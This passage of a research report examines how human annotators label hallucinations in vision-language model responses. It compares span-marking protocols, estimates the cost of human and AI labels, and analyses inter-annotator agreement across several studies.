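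Counting unsupported claims can exaggerate the number of errors when one claim depends on another. If there is no scale in the image, "she is weighing oranges" and "the scale is brass" are both unsupported, although the model made only one mistake. *VCap*'s annotators judge each proposition independently, while someone marking spans could cover the whole phrase with a single mark. The same description may therefore have more errors under one protocol than under another.

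### Newer span labels and corrections

Later datasets define more tightly which words an annotator should mark. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) wanted the marks to guide editing, so that replacing the marked words would be enough to fix the caption. If a caption mentions a cabinet "revealing several books" and the objects are boxes, the annotator should mark only "books". They had 211 crowdworkers click on the wrong words in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models and sort the errors into six types. The marked stretches averaged between one and three words, depending on the type.

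Objects made up 41.6% of these errors, almost exactly their share in Yu and colleagues' corrections. Attributes made up 31.1%, compared with 10.0% in the corrections. The two projects used different models and categories, so the higher share for attributes doesn't show that newer models make more mistakes about colour.

For the editing task, Wada and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, insert errors into descriptions in which annotators had found no hallucinations. The original text served as the correction. This produced 20,000 examples without people writing any corrections, but the errors are a language model's imitations of visual mistakes. Any real error that the annotators missed also remains in the supposedly correct version.

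Mickus and colleagues likewise told annotators to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. Annotators were to prefer content words and avoid marking whole sentences. If they found nothing wrong, they had to write "No hallucination" in a comment box. This partly fixes the problem with M-HalDetect's rules, because it distinguishes a response that someone checked and found clean from one that someone skipped. But if an annotator marks some errors in a response and misses another, the missed error still counts as accurate.

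The full guidelines are also stricter about hedging than the paper's summary of them. Annotators were to leave the words "it looks like" unmarked but still check the claim after them, so "it looks like she is weighing oranges" still contains an error if the image shows no scale.

Even with these instructions, annotators draw the boundaries of errors differently. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition that used Mickus and colleagues' data. A model described a protest banner as containing "mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign". Two annotators marked this passage as an error of the "other" type, and one of them also included the word before it. The third marked only two parts of the passage and labeled them as misread text. All three marked the word "smiley" later in the response.

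The dataset keeps these differences, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no label has to choose a threshold. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, 74.7% of the English training responses contain a span marked by at least one of the three annotators. Individual annotators most often marked nothing in the model-written responses, so requiring marks from two annotators would give a lower hallucination rate from the same labels. One of the competition's scores, the overlap measure that Mickus and colleagues used to compare annotators, also requires only one annotator's mark. On that score, the best systems averaged 0.51 across four languages.

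Some protocols give annotators text to help them find errors. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), people saw the image, several captions and a list of object locations while marking wrong segments. The risk, as with the reference answers on Fang and colleagues' form, is that annotators may compare the texts without checking the image. When Wada and colleagues gave GPT-4o a human-written reference caption, it scored 27.0 out of 100 at finding and classifying errors without the image, close to its 29.4 with the image.

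Other recent datasets use models for the marking or rewriting. *HalLoc* (2025) contains 155,000 examples with labels for individual tokens. It was built by using GPT-4 and existing records of the objects in each image to insert wrong answers into otherwise correct text, so the position of each error was known from the start. For *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025), ChatGPT compared responses with known answers and rewrote the wrong ones, and the researchers kept the positions of the changed words for training. The instructions in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) call for tagged errors, reasons, severity scores and a rewritten response. Severity scores could distinguish an invented customer from a slightly wrong shade of green, which most span labels don't do. But for answers that involve complex reasoning, the instructions limit tagging to three sentences, so errors in a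 fourth would go unmarked.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have experts critique video captions that a model writes. The captions are meant to be 200 to 400 words long, which even trained experts find tiring to write. Experts first label important visual features, such as camera movement, and the model drafts a caption from those labels. An expert then writes a critique of what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model rewrites the caption, and the expert revises the critique until the caption is accurate. For the market description, the critique might read, "There is no scale or customer. There are two crates, not three, and the card says 3 euros."

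In a user study, Cen and colleagues found this faster and more accurate than editing captions by hand, as Yu and colleagues' annotators had done. They think people check details better when they don't also have to compose text. A critique can also ask for something the caption left out, whereas Yu and colleagues' annotators changed only what was wrong. However, a model rewriting a whole caption may also change correct sentences, bringing back some of the variation in wording that Yu and colleagues' corrections were meant to remove.

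## What the labels cost

Sun and colleagues give two total costs for the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. In their introduction, they cite $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences as an example of low annotation cost. In an appendix to the 2024 version, they give $5,000, including trials. The cost per comparison is therefore $0.30 or $0.50. The 28 workers made roughly 15,100 annotations in total, so the $5,000 works out to about $0.33 per annotation.

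The $0.50 is the full cost of each comparison in the finished dataset. The $0.33 is the average cost of one judgment, including those left out of the dataset. The $0.30 probably covers only the main collection, so it is the best guide to the cost of adding another comparison. Sun and colleagues don't explain the $2,000 gap between their totals. If the money went to the roughly 5,100 extra annotations, those cost about $0.39 each, more than the ones in the dataset, so the gap may include other expenses, such as the qualification test. They also don't say whether either total includes Amazon's fee, which is charged on top of the workers' pay.

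### What the workers may have earned

Without working times, hourly pay can only be estimated. In two of the worked examples that Sun and colleagues print, the pair of responses about a sleeping cat has 148 words and the pair about a shopping street has 176. At an assumed 240 words a minute, reading them would take 37 and 44 seconds, not counting the time needed to check them against the picture.

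| Time per comparison | Hourly pay at $0.30 | Hourly pay at $0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $108 | $119 |
| 40 seconds (reading only) | $27 | $30 |
| 90 seconds | $12 | $13 |
| 3 minutes | $6 | $7 |

These are estimates, and they would be lower if the totals include a platform fee. A worker who read both responses and spent another 50 seconds on the image would have earned about $12 an hour, while one who took three minutes per pair would have earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Paying by the comparison rewards haste unless someone checks the work, because a worker who clicked after ten seconds would have earned nine times as much per hour as one who took 90.

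### Other prices for human judgments

Wadhawan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) spent $1,000 on judgments of 1,680 responses for *CONTEXTUAL*, a test of how well models reason about text in images. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each response, for a total of 5,040 judgments at about $0.20 each. The task was lighter than LLaVA-RLHF's because workers only decided whether a single response was acceptable, with a correct reference answer beside it. But each verdict required three workers, so it cost about $0.60, more than a finished LLaVA-RLHF comparison. Wadhawan and colleagues also paid workers $180 to write their own answers to all 506 questions in the test, or about $0.36 an answer.

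Price depends heavily on length. In 2023, Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classifying text. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of text summaries, used that rate to estimate that a human comparison involving 304 words would cost $0.67. At the same rate, the cat pair would cost $0.33 and the street pair $0.39. Those prices are close to what Sun and colleagues paid, although Google's rate didn't include checking an image.

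Checking a very short answer can cost less than a cent. For *DreamRealm* (2026), researchers edited images so that a model's wrong answer became correct, and professional annotators checked whether the new image supported the answer. More than half of the edits concerned counting questions, where the answer is usually a number. The annotators checked 500 samples an hour, or one every seven seconds. The service charged 0.0568 yuan per sample, which is about 0.8 US cents at seven yuan to the dollar, or $4 for an hour's work. The low price reflects low labour costs as well as short answers. A paragraph with ten claims about the image would take far longer to check.

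The price of a comparison can vary widely within one project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a text-only collection by fewer than 20 trained annotators, reports that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. LLaVA-RLHF's average price is in the middle of that range.

Trained annotators in the United States or Europe cost more. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid people with degrees in English, communications or similar fields $25 an hour to mark unsupported spans in nearly 18,000 text responses that models had written from source documents. Two people marked each response, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably.

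Niu and colleagues give no total, but *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that marking the question-answering part cost about $3,000. That is $0.51 for each of the 5,934 responses, or $0.25 for each annotator's marks. Rykov and colleagues call the estimate rough, and it is probably too low. At $25 an hour, $3,000 buys 120 hours, or 36 seconds for each of the 11,868 sets of marks. Reading a response of average length, roughly 120 words, takes 30 seconds, and the annotator also had to read the source passages. At a more plausible two minutes per set of marks, the work would have cost about $9,900, before any third reviews.

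### Span labels and corrections

Span labels need not cost much more than a careful comparison, because the annotator has to read the whole response either way. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they judged pairs of long text responses. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. Marking liked and disliked spans, ticking reasons for each and then making the comparison took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. At $25 an hour, the extra time adds $0.25 to the $2.91 cost of a plain comparison.

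The overhead would probably be larger for hallucinations in image descriptions, because annotators would have to check every claim, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark every fault. The comparisons in their study were also unusually slow, because annotators had to read a source document and answers to deliberately difficult questions. If a comparison normally takes 90 seconds, 36 seconds of marking would add 40%.

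No published price exists for the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected for RLHF-V, and a table of image-text datasets in *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists their cost as not available. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 200 corrections did about as well as 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons, which cost $660 to $1,100 at $0.30 to $0.50 each. The corrections would therefore be cheaper if each cost less than $3.30 to $5.50, depending on the price of a comparison. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 8 to 13 minutes of work per correction, which seems ample for fixing two or three errors in a 64-word response.

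The calculation has the same weaknesses as the experiment it is based on. If corrections were only four times as useful as comparisons, the break-even price would fall to between $1.20 and $2.00, or three to five minutes of work at the same wage, and corrections could easily cost more than they saved.

### Large collections of image-text preferences

Papers on the large recent collections report hours or headcount more often than money. Zhang and colleagues discuss workers and costs in describing MM-RLHF but give no monetary figure. The 9,575 image questions calling for long responses took more than eight minutes each, or at least 1,277 hours in total, and they make up only about a third of the dataset.

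For *INTERMT*, a similar project, Chen and colleagues estimate that workers earned an average of $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of $3.66 in Beijing. At those wages, labeling the long image questions in MM-RLHF would have cost roughly $11,000 to $13,000, or $1.14 to $1.36 per question. Ranking four responses involves six comparisons, so each comparison would cost about $0.19 to $0.23. That is less than LLaVA-RLHF's price, but all six comparisons come from one look at one image, so they carry less information than six separate ones.

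The total cost of MM-RLHF could have been much higher. If all 50 annotators had worked full-time for the project's two months, they would have worked about 17,000 hours and earned $145,000 to $174,000. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many hours the annotators worked or what the experts' review time cost.

Chen and colleagues don't give a total cost for *INTERMT* either. They hired the workers through a company, AIJet Data, so the wages don't include whatever the company charged for managing the project and checking the results.

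*ViGoR* (2024) trained a reward model on detailed feedback about image captions. Fifteen professional annotators worked through 15,440 captions in about three weeks. If all of them worked 40 hours a week, each caption took about seven minutes, which would cost about $1 at the lower *INTERMT* wage and $2.90 at $25 an hour. The researchers first considered pictures from ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, but switched to simpler photographs from COCO because annotators found the ADE20K pictures very tiring to check. This made the work easier, but the labels provide little information about crowded scenes, where a model has more opportunities to make mistakes.

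### Where the money goes

The pay for a single judgment is often only part of the total cost. *SimpleVQA* (2025), a set of factual questions about images, paid annotators the equivalent of $1 per question for about 2,025 questions. The total was about $5,202, or $2.57 per question, because the annotators also checked the questions, the answers and some tasks derived from them.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, gives a fuller breakdown of costs. The researchers hired people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, at £9 an hour. Of the £312 they spent on 5,000 labels, 52% went to the main round of labelling, 17% to a pilot, 6% to a test and 25% to Prolific's fee. LLaVA-RLHF's $3,000 is 60% of its $5,000, similar to the main round's share here.

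Qualification and training add little to the cost of each label when each worker labels many items. *HL Dataset* (2023), which asked crowdworkers for confidence scores on image captions, reports that the qualification task cost $93 and the collection itself $1,938. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024), a text-only project, paid annotators $5 for a 25-minute tutorial and $2 for reading feedback on their work. The same payments to LLaVA-RLHF's 28 workers would have come to $196, or two cents per comparison. If a worker labelled only 30 comparisons, though, the training would have added $0.23 to the cost of each.

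Review costs more because its cost grows with the dataset. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching for information with images and text, annotators spent ten minutes on each question and validators spent another four. At the base rate of $7 an hour, each label cost $1.17 and validation added $0.47.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons would have cost with more safeguards. The estimate below assumes a wage of $12 an hour, a platform fee of a third of the workers' pay, as on Prolific, and a pair of responses with 150 words and ten claims to check. It adds a second annotator for every pair and an audit of 20%, the share that Chen and colleagues audited.

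| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 150 words at 240 words a minute | $0.13 |
| Checking the image | Ten claims at 5 seconds each | $0.17 |
| Second annotator | Same time again | $0.29 |
| Audit | One more judgment for 20% of pairs | $0.06 |
| Platform fee | One third of the pay above | $0.21 |
| Training | $7 for each of 28 workers | $0.02 |
| Total | | $0.88 |

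At this price, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $8,800, while Sun and colleagues spent $5,000. The first annotator's work accounts for only a third of the $8,800. The most uncertain figure is the five seconds per claim. Confirming that an apron is green takes a moment, but counting people in a crowd or finding a small price card can take much longer. At 15 seconds per claim, each comparison would cost about $1.86.

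A project can save money by repeating only some of the labels. At LLaVA-RLHF's 69% agreement rate, two annotators would disagree on about 31% of comparisons. Bringing in a third annotator only for those takes an average of 2.31 judgments per comparison, instead of the three needed when three people judge every one. A project with a smaller budget could collect second labels for a random sample, which is enough to measure agreement but leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. How much a second label improves accuracy depends on how often the first is wrong.

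These totals rarely include researchers' own time. Wadhawan and colleagues wrote the questions and reference answers for their test themselves because the task took Mechanical Turk workers too long for a limited budget. Some of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* researchers also annotated data. A dataset can therefore look cheap because a university or company was already paying its most skilled annotators.

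### What AI labels cost

Li and colleagues paid far less for labels from GPT-4V. They put the cost at $0.004 per sample, which consisted of an image, an instruction and four responses. GPT-4V scored all four responses for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics in a single request, which saved money because the image and instructions were sent only once. At $0.004 each, the 82,400 samples would have cost about $330, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 399,400 preference pairs they yielded.

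Li and colleagues describe their cost per sample as about 1/45 of LLaVA-RLHF's, but the figures in their own table, which include $0.50 for a LLaVA-RLHF comparison, give a ratio of 1/125. Even at $0.30 per comparison, the ratio would be 1/75. The samples also differ in size, since each of theirs covers four responses and each of LLaVA-RLHF's covers two.

Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's span labels for their text-only dataset, PsiloQA, cost $535, and that the human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000. PsiloQA has about 70,000 responses, nearly twelve times as many as that part of RAGTruth. The AI labels therefore cost about 0.8 cents per response, while the human labels cost 51 cents, or 66 times as much. The $3,000 is probably an underestimate, and neither dataset contains images.

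The hate speech study shows the same effect of dataset size. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled 25,974 comments for $28 through a batch-processing service. The researchers describe human labelling as roughly ten times as expensive, which is consistent with comparing that $28 to the $316 they allot to 3,800 human training labels. Each human label cost 8.3 cents and each GPT-5.2 label cost 0.11 cents, so per label the human work was 77 times as expensive.

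Labelling an image costs more than labelling a short comment, because the model also has to process the picture. AI companies charge by the token, with separate rates for what goes into the model and what comes out:

cost = input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate

Rykov and colleagues used rates of $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in 2025. A request to compare two responses might include 1,000 tokens for the image, 300 for the instructions and 200 for the responses, and the model might write 200 tokens to explain its choice. The input would cost $0.006 and the output $0.0032, or about 0.9 cents in total. This is an estimate because the number of tokens per image depends on the model and the resolution.

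If the model reasons at length before it answers, using another 2,000 output tokens, the cost would rise to about 4 cents per comparison at the same rates. Running each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders to check whether the model favours one position, would double that to about 8 cents. Even then, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $820, a sixth of what Sun and colleagues spent. Smaller models cost less. *Re-Align* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to build an entire set of image-text preferences for about $90.

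Some projects use models to reduce the human work instead of replacing it. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models first ranked the responses, and annotators started from that ranking. For *DreamRealm*, a model screened nearly 92,000 edited images by answering the question without seeing the intended answer. About 43,000 passed, leaving people less than half of the images to check. At the price per sample, checking those would have cost about $350.

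Checking AI labels by hand quickly becomes more expensive than producing them. An AI label costs 0.9 cents per comparison. If a person rechecks one in ten comparisons at $0.29 each, this adds about 3 cents per comparison across the whole set, about three times the price of the AI label.

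## How often annotators agree

Second labels and reviews add a lot to the cost of a dataset, and the need for them depends on how often annotators disagree. In studies of image-text responses, two annotators give the same answer 69% to 98% of the time. Carelessness can't explain the whole range, because trained and well-briefed annotators appear near both ends.

### Agreement on comparisons

Sun and colleagues report that LLaVA-RLHF's Mechanical Turk workers agreed on 69% of a held-out set of comparisons, but don't give the size of the set. With 500 comparisons, sampling error alone would put the true rate between 65% and 73%. With 100, the range would be 60% to 78%.

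They also don't explain how they calculated the 69% figure. It is probably the share of worker pairs who chose the same response. If it were instead how often each worker sided with the majority, the workers would have done worse than random guessers. Three people guessing at random would side with the majority 75% of the time, because all three would match a quarter of the time and two of the three would be in the majority otherwise.

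If both responses were equally likely to win, the workers would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. Their 69% agreement then gives a kappa of (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This conversion depends on how Sun and colleagues treated ties, which they don't report. If the 69% refers to the form's first question, about hallucinations, workers had three possible answers, because they could declare a tie. Suppose 40% of answers were ties, roughly the rate among the three evaluators who later compared LLaVA-RLHF with its starting model, and each response won 30%. Chance agreement would then be 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%, and kappa would be 0.53. If Sun and colleagues instead dropped every comparison that a worker called a tie, the 69% doesn't measure agreement on the closest pairs.

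If the 69% refers to the final winner, 0.38 is about right, but the figure mixes judgements of accuracy with judgements of helpfulness. For example, if hallucination decided 60% of the comparisons, with 80% agreement, and helpfulness decided the other 40%, with 52.5% agreement, overall agreement would be 69% even though the workers were close to guessing about helpfulness. It is just as possible that they mostly agreed about helpfulness and were close to guessing about hallucination.

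Yu and colleagues claim that annotators usually can't agree on an overall ranking. A disagreement rate of 31% gives this some support, but "usually" would mean more than half the time.

Agreement was higher in *INTERMT*, whose workers had already annotated images and text for commercial models. Chen and colleagues report agreement on each of the nine qualities the workers scored. For three qualities, they also report agreement when workers wrote out their reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements.

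| Quality | Agreement | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *Each turn* | | |
| Image-text consistency | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Visual quality | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Coherence with the conversation | 85.9% | |
| Text quality | 86.3% | |
| *Whole conversation* | | |
| Awareness of context | 82.1% | |
| Helpfulness and completeness | 81.4% | |
| Recognition of crucial steps | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Image-text consistency | 80.6% | |
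| Consistency of style | 83.2% | |

Workers agreed least about image-text consistency over a whole conversation and most about text quality, which they could judge without looking at an image. The difference was 5.7 points, slightly more than the two margins of error combined. Chen and colleagues write that written feedback brought a benefit of 5 to 10 points, but the gains in their table are 4.4, 1.7 and 4.6 points. The margins of error overlap for all three, so the benefit may be smaller still.

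These percentages aren't directly comparable with LLaVA-RLHF's 69%. It's unclear from the table whether workers' scores or their preferences had to match. The 82.8% agreement on single-turn image-text consistency would correspond to a kappa of 0.66 if workers chose between two equally likely options, 0.77 if they used all four scores (0 to 3) equally often, and about 0.50 if 80% of turns received the top score.

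The quality that annotators scored is also different. Many of the images in *INTERMT* came from image generators, so a low score could mean that the picture failed to match the text. Scores for image-text consistency also correlated closely with scores for visual quality (up to 0.81), so some of the agreement about consistency may come from a shared liking for good pictures.

### Agreement on whether there is a hallucination

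Other studies asked people to judge one item at a time. In *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had annotators answer yes-or-no questions about images for the VHTest benchmark. For *HALP* (2026), a study of how to predict hallucinations before a model starts writing, experts labelled hallucinations in a sample of examples. Chen and colleagues (not the *INTERMT* group) had annotators check individual claims for their benchmark, MHaluBench. Mickus and colleagues had annotators mark errors in whole responses, so the marks also show whether the annotators found any error in a response.

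| Study | Item judged | Annotators | Sample | Reported agreement | Pairs of annotators who match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes-or-no question about an image | Four | 100 questions | 0.958, Fleiss's kappa | 98% |
| *HALP* | Example from a vision-language model | Three experts | 200 examples | 0.89, Fleiss's kappa | At least 94% |
| Chen and colleagues (MHaluBench) | Single claim | Three, graduate level | Claims from 620 examples | 0.822, Fleiss's kappa | 91% |
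| Mickus and colleagues, human-written | Whole response | Three per response | 1,600 responses | 0.57, fixed-chance alpha | 78.5% |
| Mickus and colleagues, model-assisted selection | Whole response | Three per response | 9,200 responses | 0.46, fixed-chance alpha | 73% |
| Mickus and colleagues, random model outputs | Whole response | Three per response | 9,200 responses | 0.41, fixed-chance alpha | 70.5% |

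The last column is an estimate that puts the studies on one scale. Mickus and colleagues used a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, with chance agreement fixed at 50%. An alpha of 0.41 therefore means that pairs matched 70.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41). The conversion for MHaluBench requires the share of claims that were hallucinated. Chen and colleagues reported the accuracy of automatic detectors on the benchmark, both overall and separately for hallucinated and non-hallucinated claims. Those figures imply that about 55% of the claims about captions and answers were hallucinated, so chance agreement was close to 50% there too.

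Huang and colleagues' agreement score of 0.958 is about what would result if one of the four annotators dissented on about four of the 100 questions. They designed the questions to have clear answers. A worker looked at each generated image, wrote a question about it and discarded the image if no unambiguous question was possible. A typical question asks whether the pear in a picture is square. The questions were still hard for models, and GPT-4V answered only 61% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

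But the annotators in that test answered the questions themselves rather than judging a model's responses, so the kappa of 0.958 measures how far people agree on the answer key. It doesn't cover VHTest's open-ended version, for which people compared models' free-text answers with a reference answer.

MHaluBench is closer to the task of labelling responses. ChatGPT split each response into short claims, and annotators decided whether each one was hallucinated. In 220 of the 620 examples, however, annotators instead checked a generated image against the claims in the request. They could also hold back uncertain cases for a later majority vote. If Chen and colleagues calculated their kappa of 0.822 after that vote, or left those cases out, it overstates how often the annotators agreed on their own.

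Mickus and colleagues' much lower figures came from trained annotators, mostly university students with an advanced or native command of the language. They earned about €15 an hour, practised on sample items, attended a briefing and could ask questions throughout. Even so, the three annotators split two to one on about 44% of the random model outputs, 40% of the responses chosen with a model's help and 32% of the human-written ones.

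The random outputs were probably harder to judge than everyday descriptions, because the images and questions came from two collections designed to mislead models, with false-premise questions and odd subjects such as three-legged cats. For the human-written responses, writers used the same kinds of image and question but put one deliberate error in each answer. Their instructions required an error that an annotator could find by looking at the image.

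Annotators still left some of these deliberate errors unmarked. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign of limits to how subtle a judgement to expect from annotators. It also means that some disagreement comes from annotators failing to mark real errors, not only from differences of opinion.

### Differences between models, languages and spans

Mickus and colleagues also broke down agreement by language and by the model that generated the response. The figures below cover the random and model-assisted responses. Span overlap is the shared fraction of the marked text, averaged over pairs.

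| Responses | Agreement on presence | Span overlap |
|---|---|---|
| *By model* | | |
| Gemma3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| InternVL3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| *By language* | | |
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| English | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on Gemma3's responses and 65% of the time on Qwen3-VL's, a larger gap than the one between random outputs and human-written responses. The same pool of annotators judged all five models' responses under the same guidelines. A study that used only one of these models would therefore have reported a higher or lower agreement rate depending on which it chose.

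The language figures are harder to interpret because each language had its own annotators. The questions were originally in English, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other three languages. The low French figure could come from the annotators, the translations or the models' French.

English responses had the second-highest agreement on whether a hallucination was present but the lowest overlap between marked spans. Annotators can agree that a response contains an error and still mark different parts of the text. In one French example, a model answered that a black sheep was grazing with its head down, and all three annotators marked this as an invention. One marked the entire 168-character answer, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones. The average overlap between their spans was about 0.59.

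Overlap is even lower for short errors. If one annotator of the market description marks "brass scale" and another marks "weighs oranges on a brass scale", the overlap is 11 characters out of 31, or 0.35. Annotators can therefore agree fairly well about the errors themselves and still have an average overlap of 0.4. This figure is also not a kappa, because it isn't corrected for chance.

Annotators also disagreed about the type of error. On responses where all three found a hallucination, agreement on its type, this time measured with the standard version of alpha, was 0.43 for random outputs, 0.50 for model-assisted selections and 0.63 for human-written responses. Annotators often confused invention with mischaracterisation. If a description mentions a brass scale but the image shows a metal bowl on the stall, one annotator may see an invented scale and another a misdescribed bowl.

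Text-only work shows a similar drop in agreement when annotators judge spans instead of whole responses. In RAGTruth (Niu et al.), pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

### Why the figures differ so much

Annotators matched at different rates on VHTest, MHaluBench and the responses that Mickus and colleagues collected, and prevalence explains little of the gap. VHTest has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, MHaluBench is nearly balanced, and Mickus and colleagues used a statistic that fixes chance agreement at 50%.

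Elsewhere, the prevalence of hallucination can affect kappa a great deal, partly because it changes with the length of the response. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used a trained detector to check descriptions of different lengths. InstructBLIP's descriptions were free of hallucinations 89% of the time at about 10 tokens, but only 36% of the time at about 81 tokens. If two annotators agreed on 90% of the descriptions in each group, kappa would be about 0.49 for the short ones and 0.78 for the long ones. The paper's "Annotation Agreement" section describes the annotators but gives no agreement figure.

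Longer responses also give annotators more to disagree about. Suppose two people agree on 91% of claims, as in MHaluBench, and their disagreements are independent. If a response contains eight claims, they would label all of them identically just under half the time. They would agree more often on whether the response contains any error, because two people who notice different errors both answer yes. But if the response is mostly correct, a single overlooked or disputed claim can make their answers differ. Chen and colleagues' annotators avoided this problem by judging single claims.

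Selecting clear cases also raises agreement. When Mickus and colleagues switched from random outputs to answers with one findable error, the share of matching pairs rose by 8 points. This is the best evidence for the effect because the annotators, guidelines and types of question stayed the same. Huang and colleagues went further and discarded images that allowed no clear question, which probably explains much of their near-perfect agreement.

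A reference answer also helps annotators agree. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a text-only study, two annotators checked responses from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. The annotators also had a firm rule for doubtful cases, which counted a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. A photograph has no reference answer unless someone writes one, and the writer has to make the same difficult judgements.

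The effect of training is harder to determine. The studies with graduates or experts report high agreement, but the VHTest and MHaluBench annotators also had easier units to judge. Mickus and colleagues' students had training and support, yet their agreement on random outputs was about the same as that of LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers on comparisons. Training may have helped the students, but it didn't make the task easy.

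### A sentence that careful annotators could label differently

Suppose a description of the market stall ends, "She is waiting for her next customer." Nobody else is in the photograph.

One annotator accepts that the woman is waiting for a customer, which is the natural reading because she is standing at a stall with a price on display and no customers. Mickus and colleagues' guidelines allow plausible inferences of this kind. For example, annotators could accept that a street is in Paris if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, or that a man is a teacher if he is standing in front of a class.

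Another annotator marks the sentence as a hallucination because the woman could be packing up or looking after the stall for a friend, and the photograph doesn't show which. The same guidelines support this reading, because they also classify text as hallucination when it is more specific than the image justifies. One of their examples is a restaurant described as Mexican when nothing visible identifies the food.

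Both annotators were careful, but they differ over how much evidence an inference needs, and the guidelines can't settle that for every picture. MHaluBench's annotators judged whether a claim conflicts with the image or with world knowledge. Under that criterion, both annotators would probably accept the sentence about the woman waiting for a customer, because nothing in the photograph conflicts with it. The criterion leaves less room for opinion, which may be another reason for MHaluBench's higher agreement.

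When workers compare two responses, the same difference in judgment can reverse the result. Suppose two descriptions are accurate and identical except for the sentence about the next customer, which only the second includes. On LLaVA-RLHF's form, a worker who considers that sentence a hallucination chooses the first description straight away. A worker who accepts it marks a tie, moves on to the question about helpfulness, and may well choose the second description because it says more.

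However, borderline responses are unlikely to explain all the disagreement about random model outputs. Suppose pairs of annotators disagree on half of the borderline responses, as they would by tossing a coin, and on 5% of the clear ones. Then 54% of the responses would have to be borderline to produce the 29.5% disagreement that Mickus and colleagues found. Some annotators probably also missed plain errors, as they did with the deliberate ones.

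### Crowdworkers and experts

A search found no studies in which crowdworkers and experts labelled the same image-text responses for hallucination, though some may exist. Comparing the two groups across different studies is misleading because their tasks can differ. LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons between two whole responses, while MHaluBench's graduates agreed on 91% of short claims, which they judged one at a time.

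"Expert" also has no fixed meaning in this work and can refer to researchers, linguists or anyone with a degree. The nearest evidence on images comes from captioning, where the term is used even more loosely. *EXPERT* (2025), which introduces an automatic measure of caption quality, describes two sets of human ratings for Flickr8k, an older collection of captioned photographs. Three experts rated each of 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 to 4, and three crowdworkers gave a yes-or-no judgement on each of 47,830 pairs. According to *SPICE* (2016), another paper on measuring caption quality, the experts came from a pool of native speakers.

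The two groups also had different instructions. The experts' top grade was for captions that describe the image without errors. The crowdworkers saw ten sentences under each image and selected all that could describe it. Their instructions, which *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) reproduces, required only a "good enough" description and allowed minor details to be wrong. If a caption gives the market stall three crates instead of two, an expert should withhold the top grade, but a crowdworker could still select it. Both would be following their instructions, so a gap between the two sets of ratings is not evidence that the crowdworkers were less careful.

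In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), a text-only study, two linguists checked 200 randomly chosen responses from a collection of conversations for hallucinations, using the source text behind them. Mechanical Turk workers then labelled a random sample of 4,000 responses from the same collection. The researchers compared how often each group used each category. The linguists, for instance, found that 42.3% of the responses mixed hallucinated and faithful content.

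This comparison can reveal a large difference in standards but not a small one, because a share based on 200 responses is uncertain by about 7 points either way. It also can't show whether the groups agree on individual responses. If the linguists and the crowdworkers each called 40% of responses mixed, they could still have given that label to different responses. To find out, researchers would need to give both groups the same responses and instructions, then check the disputed responses against the source, or against the image for a vision-language model.

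## Whether annotators check the image or reward fluent detail

Agreement figures can't show whether annotators check a response against the image or judge only the writing, because two annotators who both skip the image may well choose the same fluent description.

Direct evidence would come from recording where annotators looked, whether they zoomed in, how long they took, and how their labels changed when researchers hid the image. Most published evidence is indirect and consists of signs that people favour long or confident responses.

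### Records of what annotators did

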